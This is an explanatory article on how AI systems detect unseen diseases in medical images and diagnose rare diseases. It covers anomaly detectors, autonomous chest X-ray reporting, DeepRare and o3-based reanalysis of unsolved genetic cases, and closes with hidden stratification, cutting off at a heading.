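An autoencoder can rebuild some images that were not in its training data, including images of disease. Suppose a chest X-ray had only two measurements, the brightness of the left and right lungs, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In healthy people the two are equal and lie between 0.2 and 0.4. If the autoencoder compresses each X-ray to a single number, it can store the average brightness and use it for both lungs.

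A patient with pneumonia in one lung might have values of 0.9 and 0.3. The autoencoder returns 0.6 for both, which gives an error of 0.09. If the pneumonia is in both lungs, as it often is with COVID-19, the values might be 0.9 and 0.9. The autoencoder reproduces these exactly, so the error is zero, although no healthy person has lungs like that. Checking whether the code is in the normal range would catch this patient, because 0.9 is far outside it. A shorter code makes lesions harder to reconstruct, but it also blurs ribs and blood vessels, so errors rise for healthy people too.

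Averaging the squared error over the whole image can also hide a small lesion. Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels of a 224 by 224 image (50,176 pixels), and the rebuilt image is wrong by 0.2 at each of those 400. The lesion then adds 400 × 0.2² / 50,176, or about 0.0003, to the score. If healthy people's scores are around 0.010 and typically vary by 0.001, that increase is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

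The difficulty with diffusion models is choosing how much noise to add. Suppose the same lesion is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. At a = 0.9, the difference falls to 0.28, and the noise, averaged over 400 pixels, is only about 0.016. The lesion is still obvious, so the model may restore it. At a = 0.01, the difference is 0.03 and the averaged noise is 0.05, so the lesion disappears. Most of the patient's anatomy disappears too, and the model may produce a healthy chest that differs from the original almost everywhere.

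Other models estimate a likelihood, a measure of how probable an image is, and flag images with low values. A simple calculation shows how this can fail. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent values, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 among healthy people:

log-likelihood = constant − ½ × (sum of the squared values)

For a typical healthy person the sum is about 1,000, so the log-likelihood is the constant minus 500. An image in which every value is exactly 0 scores 500 higher, even though practically no healthy person has such an image. A disease that replaces the fine detail of the lung with a smooth grey patch could raise the likelihood for the same reason. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well would help in this example, but an image can show disease and still have a typical likelihood.

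HospiMedica's *AI Tool That Detect Anomalies in Medical Images* compares the task with finding a flat tyre in a set of car photographs, which is far easier than finding early lung disease on an X-ray. Early disease may change an image less than ordinary differences between healthy people do.

### A benchmark with secret anomalies

Researchers who know which anomalies are in a test can tune a method to find them. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis challenge, or MOOD, prevents this. Since 2020 its organisers have given entrants healthy brain MRI and abdominal CT scans for training. Entrants submit a program, which the organisers run on hidden scans, some with anomalies the entrants have never seen. One task is to score how abnormal each scan is as a whole, and another is to mark where the anomaly is.

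The developers of the winning entry in 2020 blended patches from one healthy scan into another and trained a network to find them, rather than relying on reconstruction. This is close to training on known outliers, except that the outliers are artificial, and it should work best when a real disease also looks like something out of place. Analysing that first round, the organisers found that every program's performance varied greatly between kinds of anomaly, and they thought it too early to recommend such programs for clinical use.

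### Looking for COVID-19 without training on it

COVID-19 let researchers test the idea on a disease that had actually been new. *Viral Pneumonia Screening on Chest X-ray Images Using Confidence-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to flag viral pneumonia of any cause, because a cluster of such cases may be the first sign of an outbreak.

Their model has one network that extracts features and two modules that use them. The first module gives an anomaly score, and the second estimates the confidence in that score. The system flags an X-ray if the anomaly score is high or the confidence is low, so an image that the first module handles badly still reaches a doctor.

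The training data had no COVID-19 cases, but they included 5,977 X-rays of other viral pneumonias, labelled as anomalies, and more than 37,000 X-rays of healthy people and patients with non-viral pneumonia. The model was therefore tested on a new disease from a familiar group. On 106 COVID-19 images and 107 normal ones, it had an AUROC of 0.836, a sensitivity of 71.7% and a specificity of 73.8%. It missed 30 of the COVID-19 images and wrongly flagged 28 of the normal ones.

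All the controls in this test were normal, so the model only had to separate sick lungs from healthy ones. The images came from six institutions, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether each supplied both COVID-19 and normal images. If some supplied only one kind, differences between scanners could have helped the model tell the two apart. The test also used single X-rays, so it does not show whether the system would have noticed a cluster of unusual cases among ordinary winter pneumonias.

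Peng, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19-CT-CXR*, came closer to training without any information about the new disease. They used 37,829 X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health collection that predates the pandemic. These included images with 14 kinds of abnormality and images with no findings, all of which counted as normal. The method was generative adversarial, meaning that one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. On 184 COVID-19 and 184 other images, the AUROC was 0.828, with a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 76.5%.

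Software had extracted the COVID-19 images from figures in journal articles, while the other images came from the NIH collection. Journals may crop, compress or label such figures, and a model trained only on hospital files could flag them for those reasons alone. In discussing influenza images they gathered the same way, Peng and colleagues also warn that researchers may publish extreme cases more often than typical ones. The AUROC of 0.828 is therefore weak evidence that the model could detect COVID-19.

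The even split between the two groups also inflates the positive predictive value, which was 77% in the test. If one patient in 100 had COVID-19, this value would be about 3%.

Khan, Khoshbakhtian and Ashraf (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic*, tried an ordinary autoencoder that compresses each X-ray into 128 numbers. They used a public dataset called COVIDx, with 8,851 healthy images, 6,052 of other pneumonias and 498 of COVID-19, and changed what counted as normal:

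| Images counted as normal | AUROC for detecting COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.765 |
| Healthy people and other pneumonias | 0.690 |
| Other pneumonias only | 0.678 |

The second row is closest to what a hospital would face at the start of an outbreak, when wards already hold patients with ordinary pneumonia. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to COVID-19 looking like other pneumonias on X-rays, where both can cause hazy or solid white patches. Adding a second, adversarial network did not help. One version reached 0.755 with healthy images as normal, and another 0.511, which is close to chance.

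Khan and colleagues do not discuss where the images came from. Xu and colleagues list the sources of the COVID-19 images in a later version of COVIDx, and all six are collections made for COVID-19. The healthy images in the earlier version probably came from elsewhere. But if the healthy images and the images of other pneumonias share a source, a difference in source should make COVID-19 stand out about equally from both. The drop from 0.765 to 0.690 would then suggest that at least part of the first result came from visible lung disease. The 0.690 could reflect the disease, the source or both.

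Ordinary classifiers also have this problem. Shah and Shah (2021), in *Advancement of Deep Learning in Pneumonia/Covid-19 Classification and Localization*, describe pneumonia models that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, a kind of feature known as a shortcut. A classifier learns a shortcut during training, but an anomaly detector can benefit from a difference in source the first time it appears, because it is designed to react to anything unfamiliar.

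### Software that signs off normal X-rays

The closest thing to this in clinical use is software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this in 2022. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink searches each image for 75 abnormalities, such as tuberculosis and fluid in the lungs. If it finds none, it writes a normal report. Otherwise, it forwards the image to a radiologist.

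ChestLink therefore treats an image as normal when it finds nothing on a list, rather than learning what normal looks like. Its safety depends on setting the threshold so low that even a faint suspicion sends the image to a radiologist, so most normal images still go to one. According to MedImaging, the company tests ChestLink on a hospital's past images, then runs it for a period with people checking its reports, before the hospital lets it report alone.

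Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients, 1,100 of them abnormal. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives its sensitivity as 99.1%, so it missed about 10 of the abnormal images. It could have removed up to 28% of the 429 normal images from the queue. In a news release quoted by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Plesner said the team had not found a single major mistake. Still, if ChestLink had signed off about 120 normal and 10 abnormal images, roughly one in 13 of them would have been abnormal. The share is that high partly because most patients in the study had an abnormal X-ray.

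Results from Finnish primary care are similar. Oxipit reports that its software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 X-rays, and missed no critical findings. That means it signed off about 1,690 normal images and missed about 10 abnormal ones.

A larger British study, presented at a radiology meeting in 2024, used 82,761 existing reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says that ChestLink classified 9,821 images as normal with high confidence, about a quarter of those that clinicians considered normal. In 426 cases, it classified an image as normal when a clinician had reported an abnormality, and the researchers judged 15 of these clinically significant. A language-processing tool had sorted the clinicians' reports into normal and abnormal, so some disagreements may result from errors in the sorting or in the original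 reports.

There is more detail about individual misses for a different, unnamed product. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's group used it off-label on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. The vendor took the tool's scores for 85 findings, put them on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole image. Two radiologists had separately labelled 1,231 images as remarkable, meaning that they showed something of clinical interest, and 730 as unremarkable. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds, which convert to these approximate numbers of images:

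| Sensitivity | Unremarkable images signed off | Remarkable images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 |
| 99% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 |
| 98% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 |

Moving from the second threshold to the third doubles the misses and frees only about 40 more images. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes some of the critical findings the tool missed. At 98%, it missed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and a catheter that might have entered the wrong vein. It caught both at the stricter thresholds. At every threshold, it missed a faint rib fracture that the original radiology report had also missed.

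Radiologists missed more images overall, with a sensitivity of 87.2%, but their misses were less serious on average. When the researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity, it had a critical miss rate of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for radiologists, according to HCPLive. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in. The tool had only the image, while a doctor who knows that a patient has just returned from a region with an unexplained outbreak would look at a faint shadow differently.

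By 2026 the approach had become an established product and had begun to spread. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and continues to offer ChestLink. Oxipit has also launched software for chest CT and bone X-rays, which it calls a first step towards autonomous reporting beyond the chest X-ray. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that another company, Vara, gained European certification in September for autonomous reports on normal breast-screening exams. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers a chest X-ray product from Aidoc that writes preliminary report text.

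These miss rates combine all abnormal images, so they do not show how often a disease outside the list would be missed. A new infection that causes white patches in the lungs, as COVID-19 does, would probably look enough like a listed finding for ChestLink to forward the image, but ChestLink would not flag the disease as new. A disease with an unfamiliar sign is more worrying, because the chest X-ray model in the CheXseen experiment tended to report held-out diseases as "no disease". The 2024 Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, could not have tested this with COVID-19 because its X-rays were from 1 to 12 January 2020, more than six weeks before Denmark confirmed its first case.

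## How can AI name a rare disease of which it has seen few or no cases?

Most rare diseases already have a name and a published description, and some have a known gene or a few photographs. Software can search this information, though there is too little of it to train an ordinary classifier to recognize the disease. Existing systems search photographs of other patients, coded lists of symptoms, networks of facts about genes, or the medical literature. They can suggest what the disease might be, whereas a classifier that abstains or a detector that flags an anomaly only sends the patient to a doctor.

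### Matching a face with other patients' faces

Many genetic disorders change the shape of the face, and specialists can recognise some of them by sight. DeepGestalt, from the company FDNA, recognises about 300 syndromes from photographs. It is a closed-set classifier, so it can name only syndromes it was trained on, and it needs photographs of at least seven patients to learn each one. Many syndromes are unlikely to reach that number soon, because more than half of the genes in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, have fewer than ten entries for disease-causing variants.

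GestaltMatcher, which FDNA developed with researchers in Bonn and elsewhere, keeps the network but drops its last layer. The network first learns to classify 299 fairly common syndromes. The system then reduces any photograph to 320 features and compares them with those of each photograph in a gallery of diagnosed patients. Its first suggestion is the diagnosis of the closest match. Nearest-neighbour OOD detectors also measure distance, but they use it to flag inputs that are far from known examples. To add a syndrome, a developer only has to add a photograph to the gallery.

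The developers had 26,152 photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 syndromes. They kept the 816 rarest syndromes out of training, put about 90% of each syndrome's photographs in the gallery and tested the system on the rest.

| System | Test patients | Syndromes to choose from | Correct syndrome first | Correct syndrome in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt method | Common syndromes | 299 | 35.9% | 63.9% |
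| GestaltMatcher | Common syndromes | 299 | 21.1% | 49.1% |
| GestaltMatcher | Common syndromes | 1,115 | 20.2% | 46.9% |
| GestaltMatcher | Rare syndromes, not in training | 816 | 13.7% | 29.6% |
| GestaltMatcher | Rare syndromes, not in training | 1,115 | 7.1% | 17.7% |

The last row is closest to clinical use, since a doctor does not know in advance that the syndrome is rare. An accuracy of 7.1% is almost 80 times better than chance, but the correct syndrome was not in the top ten for more than four in five patients. Common syndromes made up about nine-tenths of the gallery in that test, so a patient with a rare syndrome had far more chances to resemble someone with a common one.

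The ordinary classifier was clearly better for common syndromes, so GestaltMatcher is most useful for syndromes that a classifier cannot cover. Training the network on more syndromes raised its accuracy on unseen ones, and in most comparisons doubling the number of syndromes helped more than doubling the number of patients. Roy and colleagues found something similar in dermatology when they added rare skin conditions to the training data.

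The gallery can also hold patients without a diagnosis, so doctors in different countries could discover that their patients share a disorder nobody has named. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* uses the same distances to compare 11 people with a newly identified disorder to 90 people with ReNU syndrome, which involves the same gene. The researchers first removed all ReNU patients from GestaltMatcher's training data, so the network could not have learned to group those faces together.

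Results also depend on which patients are in the gallery. *GestaltMatcher Database* describes a collection of 10,980 photographs covering 581 disorders, in which 67% of patients have European ancestry and 7% African. Adding patients from outside Europe improved the system considerably. A single disorder can have very few photographs. *PHIP-associated Chung-Jansen syndrome* had only 36 photographs of people with variants in the *PHIP* gene to compare, half of them from earlier publications.

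### Matching symptoms with written descriptions

Nearly all rare diseases have a list of signs and symptoms, though most are not visible in the face. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) gives each sign a standard code and arranges the codes in a tree from general to specific. Curators use the codes to describe diseases, and doctors or software can use them to describe a patient. A program then ranks the diseases by how well their codes match the patient's. The program needs no training cases, and a disease description based on one published patient may be enough.

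A shared sign should count for more if few diseases cause it. A common way to achieve this is to weight each sign by its information content:

weight = −log(share of described diseases that list the sign)

An imaginary child has five recorded signs, and the catalogue describes 8,000 diseases. Two of the diseases match the child fairly well: hypophosphatasia, an inherited bone disease, and childhood lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body. The counts and descriptions are simplified.

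| Child's sign | Diseases that list it | Weight | Hypophosphatasia | Childhood lupus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low alkaline phosphatase (a blood test) | 8 | 6.91 | 6.91 | – |
| Early loss of baby teeth | 40 | 5.30 | 5.30 | – |
| Antinuclear antibodies (a blood test) | 80 | 4.61 | – | 4.61 |
| Joint pain | 400 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fever | 800 | 2.30 | – | 2.30 |
| Total | | 22.12 | 15.21 | 9.91 |

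Each disease matches three signs, so counting matches would produce a tie. The weights put hypophosphatasia well ahead because its matches are rarer.

The tree of codes helps when a doctor's notes are vague. If the doctor recorded only "abnormal teeth", which 1,000 diseases list, the program can still match this with early tooth loss, at the lower weight of 2.08. Hypophosphatasia would score 11.99 and stay first. But if nobody had measured alkaline phosphatase, hypophosphatasia would score 8.30 and lupus would come first, even if the program had a perfect description of hypophosphatasia.

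Genetic data can narrow the list further. The program Exomiser combines the patient's HPO codes with the variants found by sequencing the exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins. It looks for variants that are rare in the population and likely to damage a gene, then checks whether diseases linked to that gene match the patient's signs.

Suppose the child has two suspicious variants. One is in *ALPL*, the hypophosphatasia gene. It scores 0.85 for likely damage, and the disease's match with the child's signs earns 15.21 of the 22.12 available points, or 0.69. The other is in a gene for inherited deafness and scores 0.95 for likely damage but only 0.05 for the match. A plain average gives 0.77 for *ALPL* and 0.50 for the deafness gene, though Exomiser uses a more elaborate formula. Lupus drops out of this list because it usually has no single-gene cause, so the ranking would miss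 the correct diagnosis if the child had lupus.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, tested Exomiser on patients from two Chinese hospitals. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first for 55.9% of 168 patients in Shanghai and 58.0% of 162 in Hunan. Genetic testing had confirmed every diagnosis, so the sample excluded patients whom exome sequencing could not diagnose, which probably made the task easier than it would be in a clinic.

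The quality of the codes matters too. *Objectivizing issues in the diagnosis of complex rare diseases* reports a test of three online diagnosis tools on 79 people with proven or suspected ciliopathies, a varied group of inherited disorders, and 38 controls. Software had extracted the HPO codes from the patients' hospital records. The best tool had an AUROC of 0.72, below the results its developers had published, and none performed as well as an expert. People with symptoms in several organs were generally easier to diagnose than those with an isolated symptom, as expected from the weighting.

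### Training on simulated patients

Researchers can also use disease descriptions to create artificial training cases. *Few shot learning for phenotype-driven diagnosis of patients with rare genetic diseases* presents SHEPHERD, which Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025) developed with the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network. SHEPHERD learns from simulated patients and a knowledge graph, which is a network that links genes, symptoms and diseases by known relations such as "this gene causes this disease".

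In the simplest form of simulation, a program starts with a disease's list of signs, removes some, makes others vaguer and adds a few unrelated ones. It can also add misleading candidate genes. The program could use the hypophosphatasia description to generate thousands of imaginary children, some without the blood test and some with an unrelated fever. A network trained on these cases learns to place a patient near the right gene or disease in the graph even when the record is incomplete.

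The graph makes it possible to link a patient's symptoms to a gene that no disease description mentions, which simple matching cannot do. Suppose no known disease involves gene A, but its protein works with the protein of gene B, and faults in gene B cause seizures and muscle weakness. If a patient with those symptoms has a damaging variant in gene A, the links between the genes give a reason to suspect that variant.

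The simulated patients, however, reflect only the descriptions and the program's rules. If curators have missed a sign, or if real patients develop signs together in a way the program does not reproduce, the network won't learn that sign or pattern from the simulated patients. Tests on real patients are therefore essential.

### Language models that search

Large language models are trained on text about many rare diseases, but they can confuse similar ones or generate false information. An agent reduces these risks by giving the model tools and letting it look up information. DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues tested against Exomiser, has more than 40 tools, including Exomiser.

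In DeepRare, a language model directs the work. The system first converts the doctor's notes into HPO codes, searches the web and a database of earlier cases, and runs phenotype-matching programs. From this evidence, the model drafts a list of diseases. If genetic data are available, it ranks the variants and revises the list. It then looks up each disease and checks whether it fits the patient. If none does, DeepRare gathers more evidence and tries again. The doctor receives a ranked list with references.

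The main tests used only HPO codes. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases on average, compared with 33.4% for the best language model used alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers matched the true diagnoses. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, but the benefit of searching was large for every model tested. On five public datasets, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 27.0% alone to 56.9% inside DeepRare.

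Adding genetic data raised the share of patients for whom DeepRare ranked the correct disease first from 39.9% to 69.1% in Shanghai and from 33.3% to 63.6% in Hunan. With that data, DeepRare beat Exomiser by about 13 percentage points in one hospital and 6 in the other.

The evidence for the rarest diseases is limited because each has few test cases. Zhao and colleagues report that among diseases with at most ten test cases, DeepRare ranked the correct answer first in more than 80% of cases for 31.8% of the diseases. DeepSeek-V3 alone reached the same level for 23.5%. A disease with only one test case scores 100% if that case is answered correctly, so these figures allow a comparison of the two systems but do not show that DeepRare is reliable for any particular disease.

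DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Shanghai, it ranked the correct disease first 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, who could use search engines but not AI. However, the physicians saw only the HPO codes, whereas in a clinic they could examine the patient, ask about the family and order another test.

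Three rare-disease specialists reviewed each of 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions were all wrong. In 41% of the cases, DeepRare had weighed the evidence wrongly. In one, it gave more weight to antinuclear antibodies, which many conditions can cause, than to a very low alkaline phosphatase. Using information content prevents this error in the worked example. In another 38.5%, DeepRare chose a disease that closely resembles the right one. For example, it often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Zhao and colleagues say that HPO codes alone could not distinguish such pairs.

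DeepRare's references received a separate score of 95.4%. Ten specialists checked the sources for 180 cases and judged whether each was reliable and relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis. Some of the faulty references had invented web addresses. Good references make a diagnosis easier to check, but the diagnosis can still be wrong.

Newer agents try to improve particular steps. *HPOQuest* (2026) presents a system that chooses which symptom to ask about next, so it does not depend entirely on what the doctor recorded. In the worked example, a good next question would be whether anyone had measured alkaline phosphatase. Hygieia, the agent in *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026), gives a confidence level with its answers, and its higher-confidence answers were correct more often. Its developers suspect that some competing models still rely mainly on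 guesswork.

### Test cases that the model may have read

Language models learn from public text, which can include medical case reports and the datasets that researchers build from them. If a test case was in that text, the model may reproduce a memorized diagnosis instead of inferring one. An agent with web access could also find the case report during the test. Phenotype matching has a milder version of this problem, because curators write disease descriptions from published cases, which may include the test case.

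DeepRare's results are consistent with some leakage of this kind. It ranked the correct disease first in 78% of 40 cases from research papers and 74% of 146 cases from MyGene2, where scientists and patients share cases, but in 29% of 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital. PubCaseFinder, which came second on the 40 cases from papers, searches published case reports, so it may have found some of the test patients' own reports.

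Zhao and colleagues offer a more benign explanation, that published cases tend to be typical and well documented. This is surely part of the reason. DeepRare also reached 58% on 975 private cases from the Shanghai hospital, which the researchers processed only on local models to protect the patients. Memorised case reports are unlikely to explain that result. The 58% and 29% figures both come from hospital records, so differences between hospitals clearly matter too.

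Training language models further on diagnostic cases has a related weakness. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that this training improved results on patients similar to those in the training cases but often worsened them on unfamiliar groups, including one of rare-disease patients. The researchers think the models had memorised links between particular diseases and symptoms. Their own system, which learned how to search through trial and error, transferred better to unfamiliar groups.

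The safest test cases are private records, or patients whose diseases first appeared in print after the model's training ended. Those patients also test whether an agent can find and use a description absent from the model's training data.

### When nobody has described the disease

All of these methods replace patient examples with knowledge already written down. Before 2020, phenotype matching could not have named VEXAS, because no catalogue had an entry for it. It would probably have given a high rank to an older diagnosis, such as relapsing polychondritis.

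DeepRare would have had the same difficulty, because it converts its suggestions into entries from Orphanet or OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, and keeps searching until a candidate passes its checks. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as choosing from 3,134 diseases, but that is the number of diseases in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The version published in *Nature*, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), gives 2,919, with the same average accuracy. The catalogues probably set the practical limit on what DeepRare can name, but an undescribed disease is excluded either way.

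Researchers identify about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year, according to Zhao and colleagues. A system that searches disease descriptions can use each new one as soon as it appears, while a closed-set classifier first needs data from enough patients to train on. New descriptions also give hospitals a reason to reopen old cases, because a genome that nobody could explain five years ago may have an explanation now.

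### Reopening 376 unsolved cases

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tested this idea with o3 Deep Research, a general OpenAI model that can search and reason about the literature. *NEJM AI* published the study in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method and results.

For each patient, the team prepared a de-identified file containing HPO codes, age, gender, occasional doctors' notes and a filtered table of genetic variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, ClinVar classification and signal quality in available family members. Most files included data from both parents. The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it.

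At least two team members reviewed each candidate using the standard rules for classifying variants. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if experts judged the variant harmful or probably harmful, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the result to the family.

The researchers first refined the method on patients whose diagnoses they already knew. They ran each case twice and counted it as correct only if both runs gave the right answer. The model succeeded in 48 of 51 cases of various rare conditions and 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In 15 further cases with long-read sequencing, which reads longer stretches of DNA, it named the right gene every time and found both faulty copies in 12. Because the researchers used these cases to improve their instructions to the model, the results may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

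Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told Spichak that the model did badly at first but later solved 19 of 20 known cases (*How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, 2026). In the remaining case, the model had found a second diagnosis that the doctors had missed.

The team then gave the model 376 cases that specialists had already analysed without success:

| Group | Diagnoses | Cases | Yield |
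|---|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 | 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 | 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 | 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 | 376 | 4.8% |

The differences between groups partly reflect how often a single gene explains the condition. With only 15 patients, the psychosis figure is very uncertain.

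Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which someone elsewhere had already made but which were missing from the records the team used. They help check that the model can find correct answers, but they gave the patients no new diagnosis. The other 11 make up 2.9% of the 376 cases. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful, so part of the model's contribution was to connect information scattered across sources.

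One of the psychosis cases required more than a database search. The model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Its output suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which would cause DiGeorge syndrome, although the input listed no such deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

Another patient, Kyra, developed muscle weakness at nine and needed a wheelchair and a ventilator by 13. She was diagnosed with a form of myofibrillar myopathy about a week before her 28th birthday. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), citing a patients' charity, reports that only 60 cases of the disease have been published. The disease has no cure, but Kyra said the diagnosis brought "clarity and closure".

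The model also identified a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* as a possible new explanation for one patient's vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their colour. Nobody has yet confirmed this link in the laboratory. Such a model can find plausible links that are absent from existing disease descriptions, but establishing a new disease takes much more evidence.

The study's largest gap is that the researchers did not measure how many wrong leads the experts had to review. They also did not measure the experts' time, the cost or any change in patients' care. If the model proposed one candidate for each patient, the experts would have reviewed about 21 candidates per diagnosis, or 34 per new diagnosis. The number would be lower if the model often gave no answer, or higher if it often gave several. The model took only six to ten minutes of computer time per case, according to ABC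 News, so expert review may well be the main expense.

The model's confidence scores could help experts decide which candidates to examine first. In the solved cases, they averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. But the reviewers of the unsolved cases could see the model's scores, which may have influenced them. Aranzazu Viñas, who studies how people use AI, told Spichak that errors may be harder to notice in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer. Her recent study suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows that it is wrong.

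The study also had no comparison group. OpenAI acknowledges that similar projects have found new diagnoses in a single-digit percentage of heavily reviewed cases, so it is unclear how many of the 18 diagnoses specialists would have found by searching an updated database. OpenAI helped support the research, and its foundation is funding the next stage. A trial that compares the model with ordinary reanalysis, and counts the wrong leads from both, would answer most of these questions.

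### Finding patients whom nobody has referred

The Boston patients had already reached specialists and had their genes sequenced, but many people with rare diseases never get that far. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, uses rules written by experts to continuously search the hospital's electronic records for children who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease. It alerts the care team, who can refer the child for testing.

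ThinkRare flags children who may have a rare disease and leaves it to specialists and genetic tests to identify which one. It can therefore work without examples or a description of the particular disease. One boy it flagged, Antony, was diagnosed with Chung-Jansen syndrome at age ten, and tests then found the same condition in his brothers and mother. The family could then get extra support at school.

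CHEO Research Institute (2026) reported in February that doctors had referred 41 flagged children for testing, and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. In August, Spichak reported 21 diagnoses and the same 70% rate. If both August figures describe the same group of children, about 30 had results by then.

That is a high success rate for a screening tool, since screening for a rare condition normally produces many false alarms. But it applies only to children whom doctors chose to test, so it is not the positive predictive value of all ThinkRare's alerts. It also doesn't show how many children with rare diseases ThinkRare missed. One of ThinkRare's project managers told Spichak that records are likely to be worse for children who are not white or who live in rural areas.

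Another approach is to write separate rules for each disease. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* covers MendelScan, which has 42 algorithms for 34 rare diseases. These can point a doctor towards a particular diagnosis, but somebody has to write and test rules for every disease added. There are thousands of rare diseases, so most will have no rules for a long time.

ThinkRare's rules also depend on how CHEO codes its records, which makes them hard to use at other hospitals. McMaster Children's Hospital was finishing its own validation in February, and two hospitals in Alberta were planning to adopt the system. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents at Boston Children's Hospital to try to make the process easier to transfer. One agent sorts the hospital's codes, others train a prediction model and apply it to the records, and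 another reads a sample of each candidate's notes to check whether testing makes sense.

The prediction model learned from patients who had received genetic tests or diagnoses. On 12,591 held-out patients, it distinguished those who had received a test or diagnosis from those who had not with an AUROC of 0.81. Training on this target may teach the model which patients doctors usually refer, causing it to miss the kinds of patients they overlook.

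Among 175,842 eligible patients, a modified version of ThinkRare flagged 2,678. Liu and colleagues then looked at patients flagged by both ThinkRare and the prediction model. A genetic counsellor who did not know the systems' ratings reviewed 15 of these patients who had no record of later testing, and judged 12 worth contacting. This result is encouraging, but with only 15 patients, the true share worth contacting could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

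The researchers also checked a register of children who had undergone genetic sequencing for rare diseases, 2,049 of whom were eligible for screening. Only 3.5% of these, about 72 children, had both a ThinkRare flag and a score of at least 0.20 from the prediction model. A lower threshold would identify more children, but each extra candidate needs a chart review and perhaps a genetic test, so the hospital's capacity largely determines how many patients it can look for.

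## Do diagnostic models recognise a known disease when it looks unusual?

A diagnostic model can perform well on a disease overall and still miss one form of it. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that differ in density and position, and a developer who records only that label cannot tell whether the model finds every kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

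Averages hide small groups very effectively. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people who are having heart attacks, and 50 of them have no pain, which is close to the share in the Brazilian registry:

| | Patients | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pain | 950 | 931 | 98.0% |
| Without pain | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

A developer who sees only the bottom row would probably be satisfied. Even if the model missed all 50 painless heart attacks, overall sensitivity would fall only to 93.1%. A smaller test of 100 patients would include about five without pain, too few to reliably measure the model's sensitivity for painless heart attacks.

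Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of this in a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by type. The model detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. These two groups account for most of the roughly 12 fractures it missed.

### The chest drain

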